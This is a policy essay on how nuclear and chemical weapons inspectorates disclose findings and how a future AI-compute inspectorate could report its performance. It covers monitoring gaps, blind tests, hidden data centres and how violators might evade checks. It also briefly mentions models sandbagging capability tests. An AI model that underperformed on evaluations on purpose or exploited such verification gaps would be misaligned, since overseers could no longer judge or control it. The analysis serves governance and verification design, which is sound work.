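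Weichselbraun, who had been an intern in the safeguards department, told McIntosh and Burr that she thought the Agency was "very afraid of criticism". She believed that secrecy also kept it from getting credit for good work, and she did not accuse it of hiding poor work. Rockwood had argued in 2014 that a perceived lack of transparency was increasing distrust of the Secretariat. In *IAEA Safeguards* (2019), Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues recommended more consultation and urged both the Secretariat and member states to rebut baseless challenges to the Agency's authority. An inspectorate that answers political attacks publicly has less need to protect itself through secrecy.

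At the 2015 panel, Andreas Persbo, who then ran Vertic, a verification research group in London, asked why the IAEA did not put the SIR on its website. Rockwood answered that the Secretariat had made "numerous proposals" to the Board to release it, and that she agreed with them. She gave no dates, and the Secretariat's 1996 proposal had leaned against release. But if her account is right, the Secretariat has not seen publishing the SIR as a serious threat to its independence, and the main resistance has come from governments on the Board.

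## How has restricted information become public, and with what effect?

Restricted information becomes public when someone leaks a report, when a reader compares published lists, or when a government quotes from a document in a speech. There is no public evidence that any of these disclosures led a state to shut inspectors out. The drawback is that whoever passes on the information also decides which parts the public hears.

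### The leak of the report for 2012

Soon after the IAEA's Board met in early June 2013, someone leaked the full SIR for 2012 to the media. Within three weeks the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published Pierre Goldschmidt's *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2013). Goldschmidt had run the IAEA's safeguards department before Heinonen, so he knew what these reports usually contained.

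Most commentators focused on the section about difficulties, especially late paperwork. Of the states with additional protocols, 22 sent no declarations under them in 2012, and 16 of those had never sent their first. Another 24 left out some required declarations, and another 53 sent some late. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Verification*, a chapter of its public annual report for 2018, 119 states had additional protocols in force at the end of 2012. Since 99 of them had sent declarations late or not at all, only about 20 had met every deadline.

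Goldschmidt thought the attention to additional protocols missed a broader problem. Several states with significant nuclear activities but no additional protocol had sent their accounting reports more than 40 days late. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| State | Reports more than 40 days late | Share of the reports due | Reports due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | More than 180 | 18% | About 1,000 |
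| Egypt | 20 | 4% | About 500 |
| Syria | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| Thailand | 16 | 81% | About 20 |

Brazil had the most late reports and Syria the highest share, although Syria, then in a civil war, owed only two. Thailand's record is probably the most telling, since it had few reports to send and sent most of them late. Late reports do not show that any material was missing, but inspectors cannot properly check accounts that arrive more than a month late.

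Goldschmidt could also connect the figures to earlier problems in Egypt. The IAEA had reported Egypt to the Board in 2005 for repeatedly failing to declare material and facilities on time. In its SIR for 2008, it had complained that Egypt's nuclear authority lacked the power to control all the country's nuclear activities. The late reports in 2012 suggested to him that Egypt might still not have solved that problem. The public could hardly have noticed this pattern from the Safeguards Statements, which gave the standard conclusion about Egypt's declared material.

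The leaked report also counted 71 states that had not answered the Agency's requests on time. Goldschmidt was more worried that, during inspections, several states had delayed access, limited what the inspectors could do, restricted environmental sampling or refused to let them into places they had asked to see. The Agency did not name these states.

### The proposal to name obstructive states

Goldschmidt wanted the Secretariat to name, in the SIR, the states that had "deliberately and without good reasons" delayed access or environmental sampling. That would have informed other governments but not the public. If the problems in a state might point to undeclared nuclear material or activities, he suggested that the Agency name that state too, possibly in the published part of the report, as a clear warning.

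His main argument was that inspectors had run into limits on their work in every recent case where a state was later found to have broken its safeguards agreement, namely North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. He considered such limits by far the most important sign that a state might be hiding something.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it comes from states that were caught. A reader would need to know how many states obstructed inspectors but had nothing to hide. If ten states restrict access in a year and one of them has a secret programme, naming all ten casts suspicion on nine innocent countries. Goldschmidt's condition that a state must have acted deliberately and without good reason would spare some of them. But the Secretariat would then have to judge a government's motives, which is harder to defend than a statement that inspectors asked to enter a building on a certain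 date and were not let in. It could instead publish the refusal with the state's explanation and let readers judge.

The proposal seems to have drawn no public reply from the IAEA or the governments concerned. In practice, the IAEA did not adopt it. In its full report for 2019, it still withheld the names of the three states that had restricted access, even from other member states.

### Did the leak help or do harm?

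In 2019, 23 states sent no declarations under their additional protocols, and 16 of those had never sent any. The numbers were almost the same in 2012, though the states may have been different and fewer states had additional protocols then. Publicizing the total evidently did not solve the problem, perhaps because a total does not embarrass any particular state.

The four states in Goldschmidt's comparison were publicly named. Thailand brought an additional protocol into force in November 2017, but Brazil, Egypt and Syria still had none at the end of 2019. No public evidence links Thailand's decision to the leak, which had happened more than four years earlier.

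The leak came too late to have caused the slowdown in governments' acceptance of additional protocols. These protocols are voluntary, so a serious breach of confidence might discourage governments from accepting them. The number of states with one rose by 25 in the three years to the end of 2012, but by only 15 in the six years to the end of 2018, after the leak. However, the yearly increase had already fallen from ten in 2011 to five in 2012, and fewer states were left to join.

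A leak could also do harm by making officials more cautious about what they write. The goal attainment figures that Heinonen wanted back disappeared from the SIR between the reports for 2010 and 2014, a period that includes the leak. The Secretariat's new way of planning inspections is a more likely explanation than the leak. The leak may have made the Secretariat warier of publishing its own failures, but there is no evidence for this. The Agency also kept the tables for each state, which a government worried about leaks would presumably have wanted to remove first.

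### The reports that went online

Several later reports are online in full. The blog Arms Control Law posted the SIR for 2014 in July 2015, the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) in May 2019, and the report for 2019 on 12 May 2020, 13 days after its official date. The blogger wrote that the report for 2019 came from "a friend acting in the interest of transparency", and also posted an annex describing the facilities under safeguards around the world.

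That annex is an obvious case for checking whether publication threatens the security of nuclear sites. No public evidence links it to a theft or an attack, but this is only mildly reassuring because governments might keep such a link secret.

Officials don't usually confirm that a leaked text is genuine, so a reader has to consider whether it is. The Safeguards Statement for 2019, which the IAEA released that June, provides a good partial check because its counts of states and spending figures match those in the leaked copy. A forger could still have altered the restricted parts, but that seems unlikely, especially as the Arms Control Association reported much of the same content from its own copy.

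The leaks are patchy, which makes them a poor substitute for publication. Someone tracking a figure from year to year can find it in the reports for 2014, 2015, 2018 and 2019, but has to guess it for 2016 and 2017. The gaps were a problem even for Goldschmidt, who worried that the IAEA had stopped sending expert missions to help countries improve their nuclear accounting, because no SIR known to the public had mentioned one since 2009. The Agency did send such a mission to Mexico in 2018. Member states could look up what had happened in the meantime, but outsiders could not tell whether the missions had stopped or the pages mentioning them had not leaked.

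### Working out a name from public lists

The Secretariat reported on the first page of the SIR for 2019 that one state had lost the broader conclusion, but did not name the state. A reader's note on the leaked copy online identifies it as Libya, though people could work that out without the leak.

The totals alone give little away:

| States | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Broader conclusion | 70 | 69 |
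| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation still under way | 59 | 62 |
| Integrated safeguards | 67 | 67 |

The names of the states are much more useful. The IAEA's public annual report for 2018 listed the 67 states under integrated safeguards, which require the broader conclusion. Libya was one of them, so it must have had the broader conclusion for 2018. The published background to the Safeguards Statement for 2019 listed all 69 states that had the conclusion that year. That list included all of the 67 except Libya, which had moved to the list of 62.

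Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, which works on safeguards, made this comparison in *国際原子力機関（IAEA）による「2019年版保障措置声明」の公表について* (2020), a Japanese summary of the published Statement. Its editors also explained the other changes. The list of 62 had gained Libya, Benin and Ethiopia, the last two because their additional protocols had just come into force. The number of states under integrated safeguards had stayed at 67 only because Liechtenstein joined in the year that Libya dropped out, so the total alone did not show that the group had changed.

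Leaving Libya's name off the first page therefore protected very little once the Agency published the lists. It may have been a courtesy, or a way to keep the name out of headlines for a few weeks. There is no sign that being identified made Libya less cooperative, and the Agency's difficulty there began before anyone could compare the lists.

Comparing lists is the fairest of the unofficial routes, because anyone with enough patience can do it without a contact in Vienna, but it doesn't show why a state was dropped. Libya had run a secret nuclear weapons programme until 2003, so a reader who learned only that it had lost the broader conclusion might easily have suspected a new programme. The real reason, that the Agency could not check material at one location, was much less alarming. The Agency gave that reason only in the restricted part of the report, which exposed Libya to more suspicion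 than a short published explanation would have done.

The method also works only where the inspectorate publishes the names elsewhere. Comparing lists does not identify the three states that restricted access in 2019. At the OPCW, a reader can sometimes make a reasonable guess. The annual report for 2024 mentions an unnamed state that had never sent its first declaration. This is probably still Tonga, which the summary for 2018 named. But if Tonga had since sent its declaration and another state had taken its place, the reader would be blaming the wrong country.

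### What governments disclose in speeches

Governments can quote from the SIR weeks before the Board discusses it. On 6 May 2020, a week after the date on the report for 2019, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Kazem Gharibabadi, said publicly that the report highlighted Tehran's cooperation. He added that cooperation was "not the only option" for Iran.

The first claim had some basis. The Agency had carried out 432 inspections in Iran in 2019, up from 385 the year before. But in a separate report that February, it had found that Iran had not complied with all of the Agency's requests to visit undeclared locations. The SIR gave no details about those requests. Until the full text appeared online six days later, most people could not check what the ambassador had left out.

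The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from the Board's June meeting, uses the SIR for 2025 much more fully. It gives the number of states with the broader conclusion (75) and the number whose evaluation was still under way (63). Australia's speech at the same meeting had left open which conclusion Ukraine received, but the EU statement regrets that the Agency was "again not able to draw the broader conclusion" for Ukraine, because the Agency could not verify certain material that Ukraine had declared earlier.

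Readers can compare these figures with older ones. The counts for 2024 were 75 and 61, so the number of states with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force rose by two. One is Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which the EU congratulated on bringing its additional protocol into force in 2025. The speech does not identify the other, and the unchanged 75 could hide one state replacing another, as the unchanged 67 did in 2019.

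A more serious weakness of speeches as evidence is that they mix the inspectors' findings with the speaker's opinions. The EU introduced its strongest passage on Iran with the words "As stressed in the report". It then blamed Iran's "persistent lack of cooperation" for the Agency's inability to verify highly enriched uranium, and called this a matter of proliferation concern. A listener without the report cannot tell which of these words the Secretariat wrote and which the EU added.

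The choice of subjects is also political. The EU attributed the gap in Ukraine to "conditions outside Ukrainian control" and condemned Russia's war. This fairly explains why inspectors could not reach some material, but Ukraine had formally joined the statement, so an inspected state helped explain its own result. The EU did not discuss access restrictions imposed by states other than Iran, or how many states had delayed inspectors' visas. If the SIR for 2025 has a section on these difficulties like the one for 2019, the EU had the figures and left them out.

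Delegations make such disclosures openly, in front of the Secretariat, and then post the text online, so other governments probably don't regard every quotation from the SIR as a breach of trust. Governments benefit most from these disclosures because they can publicise a finding against a rival or a favourable figure about themselves while the full report stays restricted.

### The reports on Iran

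The SIR covers all states at once. For a few countries the inspectorates also write separate reports, and these become public much more regularly. The IAEA's reports on Iran and the OPCW's reports on Syria are equally sensitive in subject, but they reach the public very differently:

| | IAEA report on Iran, June 2026 | OPCW report on Syria, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who required it | The IAEA's Board, before each quarterly meeting | The OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Security Council, every month |
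| Marking | "For official use only" | UN document for general distribution |
| First public use | News agency quoted it on the day it was dated | Official publication |
| Official release | Six days after its date | Four days after the end of the period it covers |

The Iran report is dated 4 June 2026. The Associated Press quoted from it that same day, and the Board released the full text on 10 June, so the restriction kept it from most people for six days. In that time, journalists and researchers with a copy could shape the debate before the Board acted, while everyone else had to rely on the passages they quoted.

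In the report, the IAEA listed 22 declared nuclear facilities, gave the amounts of uranium Iran held at each enrichment level before the June 2025 attacks, and described its correspondence with the Iranian government. In February 2026, for example, it told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and asked to inspect the complex. Iran answered that the site had been the target of illegal military attacks. The IAEA also admitted that it did not know the exact location of one declared enrichment plant.

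The Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, published its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) on 9 June, a day before the official release of the IAEA report. The institute complained that the report contained much less detail on where the enriched uranium was than the Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, had given in media interviews. It found nothing in the report about other places where the material might be buried, such as the enrichment site at Fordow, and little about the extent of the damage beyond a list of affected sites. It asked the Board to order fuller reporting.

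The Agency's caution is defensible. An official report is a formal finding on which governments may base a vote, whereas in an interview the Director General can talk about what is likely. The sites had also been bombed twice in a year, and publishing a precise location might help an attacker or a thief.

But security cannot justify withholding from the Board what Grossi had already told journalists, and an official report can include uncertain information. In the same document, the Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% before the attacks, and explained in a footnote that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this. It could also have reported the uranium's possible locations, separating what inspectors had seen from what the Agency inferred. Instead, diplomats who wanted the Agency's best estimate of where the uranium was had to read the newspapers as well as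 the confidential report.

In 2013 Iran accused the IAEA of failing to protect information from inspections. As an example, it said that news of its plan to install advanced centrifuges at Natanz had reached the media after it told the IAEA about the plan on 23 January. This is the clearest case of a state objecting that a disclosure had broken the bargain in which states give inspectors access in return for confidentiality.

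Iran did not cooperate less after the leak. In its SIR for 2014, the IAEA reported that 16 of the 18 practical measures it had agreed with Iran were in place. Iran was then negotiating over its nuclear programme and had strong reasons to cooperate, so this does not prove that the leak was harmless, but it suggests that such leaks matter less to a government than what it hopes to gain from the inspections.

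Publicity is just as hard to blame for the collapse of Iran's cooperation with the IAEA in 2025. Iran suspended cooperation less than three weeks after the Board's finding against it and the first Israeli attacks. Those events would have been reason enough even if no IAEA report had leaked to the press.

### The reports on Syria

The OPCW's monthly reports on Syria become public through the UN, without a leak. In September 2013, the OPCW's Executive Council required the reports, and the UN Security Council ordered that it receive them too, through the Secretary-General. For example, Guterres (2024), in *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*, forwarded the 129th report, which covered the month to 23 June. The UN issued it as a public document dated 27 June.

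The document openly describes Syria's failings. In May, an OPCW team visited three former chemical weapons sites, took eight samples and interviewed three people. The Secretariat had "serious concerns" about unexpected chemicals in earlier samples from two declared sites, and gave Syria until 21 June to explain them. Syria replied on the last day. The Secretariat was also still waiting for Syria to answer a July 2021 question about two chlorine cylinders, which were evidence from the 2018 attack on the town of Douma. Syria had reported that the cylinders were destroyed 60 km from where inspectors last saw them, and the OPCW had not authorised the move.

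The report leaves out the details of the May visit, which the Secretariat kept for a separate report to the Executive Council, and does not name the unexpected chemicals from the two sites. Public readers still learn that a problem exists, how long it has lasted and whether Syria has answered. That is most of what they need to judge whether Syria was cooperating, but not enough to repeat the analysis.

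Syria continued to admit OPCW inspectors despite public criticism that might have been expected to end its cooperation. By mid-2024 the OPCW had published its complaints for more than ten years, and the Conference of the States Parties had suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The inspection team had still held 27 rounds of consultations with the Syrian government, although the government left many questions unanswered. Publicity seems to have done little either to reduce Syria's cooperation or to improve it. The government may have admitted the team for other reasons, such as pressure from the Security Council, and a state with more allies and less to lose might have reacted differently.

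Syria's cooperation with the OPCW improved after its government fell in December 2024. The OPCW reinstated Syria's voting rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). By September its inspectors had confirmed that the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The Syrian state news agency, which would be expected to report favourably on Syria, reported that the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, praised the country's cooperation in November (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

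Official publication also let people without diplomatic contacts use the information. Anyone, from a Syrian exile to a reporter for a large news agency, could read the report on Syria in any of the UN's six official languages and check the government's claims against it. But the public got these reports only after the Security Council acted, which it has done for very few countries. The OPCW's Executive Council, for example, left Sudan's reply about alleged chemical attacks out of its published report.

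## What would an AI inspectorate have to report for its performance to be judged?

An AI inspectorate would have to report how many of its required checks it completed, how quickly it noticed problems, and how often its inspectors caught violations planted to test them. Researchers have written in detail about how inspectors could check a data centre, but very little about how governments could judge the inspectors.

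### What the inspectors would check

Most proposals focus on AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large models. Inspectors can count and monitor chips more easily than code or data, which anyone with access can copy quickly.

One of the most detailed draft treaties comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a Coalition Technical Body as its inspectorate.

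The draft bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that its government has declared.

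Other researchers would allow larger training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An inspectorate would have far more sites to watch if it enforced the lowest ceiling rather than the highest.

Limits on computing are only a rough proxy for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on them because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to use a better test, such as whether a developer has made a convincing case that its model is safe.

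Some proposals would also have inspectors check the models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers rules on models, data and code, such as a duty to test powerful models for risks to international security. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes audits of models, information security and company governance for developers above a computing threshold. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board has also considered checks on how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly.

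*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centres as currently possible, though they need a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Establishing what the chips have computed is much harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. An inspectorate's early reports would therefore need to separate the sites where inspectors had only counted the chips from those where they had also confirmed how the chips were used.

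### What the proposals require anyone to report

The draft by Scher and colleagues contains many reporting duties, most of them for the member states:

| Information | Who provides it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Register of all chip clusters above the 16-chip limit | Member states | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 days |
| Planned transfers of AI chips | Member states | At least 14 days ahead |
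| Training runs above 10²² operations | Member states | Before the run starts |
| Reply to another state's concern | The state in question | Acknowledgement within 36 hours, clarification within 5 days |
| Findings on banned research | The inspectorate | No interval given |
| Summary of tests on AI models | The inspectorate, if it chooses | No interval given |
| Review of how the agreement is working | A conference of all parties | Every three years |

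The inspectorate must also pass all the information it receives or produces to the United States and China. This would help those two governments judge its work, but they would have to do the analysis themselves. The draft does not require the inspectorate to publish an annual report, count the checks it missed or assess its own performance. Its Technical Reviews division tests AI models, not the inspectorate's performance.

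Other researchers have deliberately left this subject out. Baker and colleagues examined verification methods but not the organisations that would use them. Koopmanschap and Barten left the question of who would run and govern the system to separate research.

Some reporting decisions have to be made early, even though it is reasonable to ask whether verification can work before designing the reports. For example, if engineers build a monitoring system that does not record its own failures, the inspectorate cannot report them later.

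Baker and colleagues come closest to a list of performance measures. They assessed each verification method on its effectiveness, false alarm rate, confidentiality, security, setup speed and cost. They had to rely on judgement because most of the methods did not exist yet, but a working inspectorate could measure its performance on nearly all of these criteria.

### What the annual report should contain

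The measures below combine those criteria with the gaps in the nuclear and chemical reports.

| Measure | Definition | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of declared sites, and of the chips in them, that inspectors visited or monitored | Shows how much of the declared computing power the conclusions rest on |
| Required checks completed | Share of planned checks that inspectors finished, for each type of site | Shows where inspectors fell short of their own standards |
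| Delay | Median and longest time from the start of a discrepancy to its discovery, and from discovery to resolution | Shows whether governments would have time to act |
| Access | Number of requests for access, and how many were refused, delayed or limited | Helps separate poor inspection from poor cooperation |
| Open questions | Number and age of the questions still unresolved at the end of the year | Reveals problems that drag on |
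| Blind tests | Share of planted violations that inspectors found, and share of compliant sites that they wrongly reported | Shows how good the inspections are |
| Conclusions withheld | Number of sites, chips and states about which the inspectorate could not reach a conclusion, with reasons | Shows what the inspectors do not know |
| Cost | Spending by the inspectorate and by site operators, for each type of site | Shows what more thorough checks would cost |

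An AI inspectorate would have to report both the share of declared computing power it inspected and the share of declared sites it visited, because large data centres hold most of the chips. Inspectors could cover most of the world's declared computing power by visiting a few big sites and still never visit hundreds of small ones. The small sites matter because 100 H100s could exceed the draft's training limit in about four months.

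The inspectorate should report completed checks by type of site, as the IAEA once did for nuclear plants. Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military ones, and rely more on automated checks there. If inspectors completed 95% of their checks at commercial sites but only 40% at military ones, an overall average could hide the shortfall at the military sites.

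The plan would also have to cover repairs. AI chips often fail, and Harack and colleagues warn that replacing them puts verification at risk unless an inspector is present. The share of repairs that inspectors supervised would therefore be one of the most useful figures on required checks.

### How fast is fast enough?

The time inspectors have to notice a violation depends on the size of the site. Scher and colleagues estimated how long different clusters would take to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations, assuming that the chips ran fairly efficiently:

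| Size of cluster, in H100s or equivalent | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | Less than 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could complete seven banned training runs in the 90 days between registers. The registers alone would therefore be far too slow to detect such runs, but the draft also requires continuous monitoring at declared sites.

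The inspectorate should report the longest monitoring gap at each type of site, beside the time a banned run would take there, because average availability doesn't show how long any single gap lasted. The IAEA's target of 99% availability for its monitoring equipment allows more than three and a half days of downtime a year. If monitoring at a site with 10,000 chips failed for that long in one stretch, the operator would have time for three banned runs.

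A single broken camera would not necessarily leave such a gap, because the draft also allows for inspectors on site, power measurements and checks built into the chips. Timing should therefore start when the remaining methods no longer meet the inspection plan.

Harack and colleagues suggest a strict rule for one speculative design, a data centre sealed in a shipping container that reports electronically without revealing its location. If the container lost contact for more than an agreed number of seconds, its owner would have to bring it in for inspection. The annual report could then give how many times containers lost contact and how soon afterwards each was inspected.

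The figures on delay are flawed because they omit any violation that inspectors have not found. In a blind test, the testers know when the violation began, so they can count a failure to find it as well as a delay in finding it.

### Refusals, vetoes and withheld conclusions

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours after the coalition's Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection. Each state can receive up to 20 such inspections a year.

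The Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory before inspectors asked to enter. A report that counted only the times a state refused inspectors entry might show none, even if the Council had blocked inspections. The inspectorate should also report how many challenge inspections states requested and how many the Council blocked.

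Withholding a conclusion would have unusually serious consequences. If the inspectorate cannot be sure enough that chips are not doing banned work, the draft requires the chips' owner to switch them off while inspectors make sure they stay off. A commercial data centre could lose all its income as a result.

The rule gives owners a strong reason to cooperate, but it also puts pressure on inspectors to say they are satisfied. The inspectorate should therefore report how many chips it ordered to be switched off, how long they stayed off, and what new evidence it relied on to let them be switched back on. Governments should ask for an explanation if the inspectorate never withheld a conclusion despite frequent monitoring failures.

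The inspectorate should also report the costs it imposes on operators. Stopping work at a data centre for a day may cost the operator far more than the inspection costs the inspectorate. It should also report any leaks of confidential information that it caused. If inspectors exposed one company's most advanced model to a rival, their success in finding violations would do little to make up for the harm to that company or its government.

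### What a blind test would involve

A blind test checks whether inspectors notice a violation without knowing it is a test. With the agreement of some site operators, a separate team could leave a rack of chips off the register, or describe a training run as ordinary use of an existing model. The inspectors would know that such tests took place, but not when or where.

Unlike the OPCW's proficiency tests for laboratories, this test would be unannounced and would cover the whole inspection, from the choice of site to the final conclusion.

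The testers should include compliant sites, so that inspectors cannot score well by reporting every site. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when there are many sites. If inspectors wrongly reported 2% of 200 compliant sites each year, they would make four false accusations annually, possibly among governments that already distrust each other.

Blind tests would matter most for rules on what a model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that inspectors need to be as capable as those they inspect to check an AI's capabilities, but not for physical verification. Inspectors can count chips without being able to design one, but to find a dangerous skill in a model they have to know how to bring it out, and a clever enough model might hide it. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could, among the open problems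 of model evaluation.

The testers could train a model to have a particular hidden ability and see whether inspectors found it. This would show only how well the inspectors found the kinds of ability the testers had thought of.

### An invented year of inspections

Suppose an agreement covers 200 declared sites, and operators at five of them are breaking the rules. The inspectorate picks 40 sites at random and inspects each once.

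The chance that inspectors visit at least one of the five is

1 − C(195,40) / C(200,40) ≈ 68%.

C(200,40) is the number of ways to choose 40 sites from 200, and C(195,40) is the number of ways to choose 40 that all follow the rules. Dividing the second by the first gives a 32% chance that inspectors miss all five violators.

If an inspection always exposes a violation, the inspectorate has a 68% chance of catching at least one of the five violators that year. If an inspection exposes a violation only half the time, each violator has a 20% chance of being inspected and a 10% chance of being caught. The chance that all five escape is then about 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of catching at least one falls to about 41%.

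In both cases the annual report would list 40 inspections and 20% coverage. A government that saw only those figures could not tell whether the chance of detection was 68% or 41%. Inspectors who miss half of the violations at the sites they visit would need to visit about 80 sites to match 40 perfect inspections.

Nobody would know in advance how many sites were breaking the rules, so the inspectorate should give results for several possibilities:

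| Sites breaking the rules | Chance of catching at least one, if inspections always work | The same, if they work half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 68% | 41% |
| 10 | 90% | 66% |

The inspectorate would have to estimate the success rate of its inspections from blind tests, and a small number of tests would leave that estimate very uncertain. If inspectors found 10 of 20 planted violations, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. With five violators, the overall chance of catching at least one would then be between about 24% and 55%. The inspectorate should report that range instead of a single figure.

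Repeated inspections would help if violators kept breaking the rules and inspectors missed them only through bad luck. With a new random selection each year, a 41% chance of detection in one year grows to about 80% over three. But if inspectors miss certain violations because their instruments cannot detect them, they will miss the same ones every year. The inspectorate should therefore report what kinds of planted violation its staff missed, as well as how many.

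The 41% also covers only violations that an inspection of a declared site could expose. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that operators described their computing truthfully, that the work they described follows the rules, that declared sites are doing no other large-scale work, and that there are no large undeclared sites. A sensible violator would cheat where detection was least likely, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest task.

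If inspectors in the invented case had a 41% chance of catching violators at declared sites but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden one, the system's overall chance of catching a violator would be closer to 10%. This may not hold if a hidden site costs too much to build or a violator spreads small violations across several tasks. Still, averaging the four results would make the inspectorate look better than it was.

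### Will staff work to the figures?

Any organisation that publishes targets gives its staff a reason to meet them in the easiest way. If the target is the number of sites visited, inspectors can choose small sites near an airport. If it is the average age of open questions, they can close questions that need more work. They can also reduce access refusals by not asking to enter places where they expect to be refused.

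This is a good reason not to judge an inspectorate by a single figure, since several of the measures can be checked against one another. An inspectorate that visits only small sites raises the share of sites it covers much more than the share of chips. The number of access requests would show whether inspectors had stopped asking for access, and the number of questions later reopened would show whether they had closed too many.

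Blind tests are harder to manipulate if the testers do not work for the head of inspections. But managers could still choose easy tests, so the report should describe how the tests were chosen and whether they were easier or harder than the previous year's.

Even with these precautions, staff would probably neglect some useful work that the figures did not measure, such as following a vague suspicion for months. The inspectorate should leave time for such work and describe some of it in words. Abandoning the figures would not remove the problem, because managers would still reward some kinds of work over others, and outsiders would not know which.

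### Could the report guide evaders?

A company or government planning to break the rules would want to know which verification methods fail. Because of this danger, Scher and colleagues' draft would restrict research that undermines verification, including training methods designed to evade the limits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also suggests that an agreement might prohibit research that endangers its verification system. An inspectorate would struggle to enforce such a rule if it published ways to deceive its own inspectors.

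But governments can judge an inspectorate without those instructions. They need to know how many disguised training runs the inspectors missed, say 6 of 20, and whether that was better than last year, but not exactly how the testers disguised the runs. Harack and colleagues make a similar separation in their design, in which both sides inspect the equipment but the inspectors keep the content of their tests secret.

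Some figures would still help a violator. Separate results for the four tasks would show which one the inspectorate did worst, so it might reasonably delay publishing them until it had fixed the problem. It should set a deadline for publication, as security researchers often do when they find a software flaw, because otherwise it could use an unfixed problem as a reason never to report the results.

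Baker and colleagues assume that a violator will find the weakest point anyway, in which case secrecy would achieve little. Secrecy may protect better against a small company than against a major power with its own intelligence agencies.

### Sites that nobody has declared

Nobody can calculate the share of hidden sites that inspectors have found, because nobody knows how many there are. Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme showed that this gap is serious. Von Knebel's *Case Study* notes that Iraq was in theory fully compliant by the standards of 1990.

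The inspectorate could count chips instead of sites. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so it could compare the number produced with the number it had located plus the number their owners had destroyed. The difference would be the number of chips unaccounted for, much like "material unaccounted for" in nuclear accounting.

An AI inspectorate would start with poor records of where AI chips are. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten report that catalogued large data centres hold only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Researchers can name the owners of 15.7 million chips but cannot always tell from this where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

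Small companies may be using most of those chips for ordinary purposes, and others may have crossed borders illegally. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Their draft would also treat broken chips as working until the inspectorate certified their destruction, so that owners could not hide working chips by reporting them as scrap.

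The number of missing chips puts an upper bound on how many anyone could be hiding, but it does not show how good inspectors are at finding hidden data centres. The inspectorate could measure that by having its search team look for data centres in an area where other staff already know the locations.

Joshua Clymer's attempt to find data centres automatically in satellite images, which Koopmanschap and Barten describe, gives an idea of the likely results. His program found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 H100s can fit in a 12-metre container and looks like many ordinary commercial buildings from outside.

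None of those sites was known to be deliberately hidden. A government could conceal a site by disguising its cooling equipment or by putting the site inside a factory that already used a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could not rule out hidden sites with even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The search results would therefore be a best case, and the inspectorate should label them that way.

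### When the rules change faster than the reports

A yearly report may be too slow for AI. A government that learned in May 2028 of a monitoring failure in February 2027 could do little about a model that a developer had trained during the failure and copied many times since. The inspectorate should report serious findings at once and publish the main figures every three months, which would fit the draft's 90-day registers. The annual report would still help explain patterns that a single quarter might not show.

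Technical progress also makes the figures harder to compare from year to year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a job that needed 10,000 chips would need about 370 after three years, the time between the draft's review conferences. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 chips, but usually not one with 370.

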